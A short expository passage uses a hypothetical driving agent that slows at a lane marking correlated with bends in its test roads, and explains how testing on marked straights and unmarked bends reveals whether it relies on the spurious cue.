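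The same reasoning applies to a driving agent. Suppose it slows down whenever it sees a certain lane marking, and on its test roads that marking always comes before a sharp bend. The marking is a useful cue on those roads. An analyst can test the agent on bends without the marking and on straight roads with it. If the agent takes the unmarked bends too fast, it is unsafe on any road network that has such bends, however well it drove in the original tests. If it slows down properly for every bend and also brakes a little at markings on straight roads, it loses some time, but the extra braking may be harmless if the cars behind have room to react.
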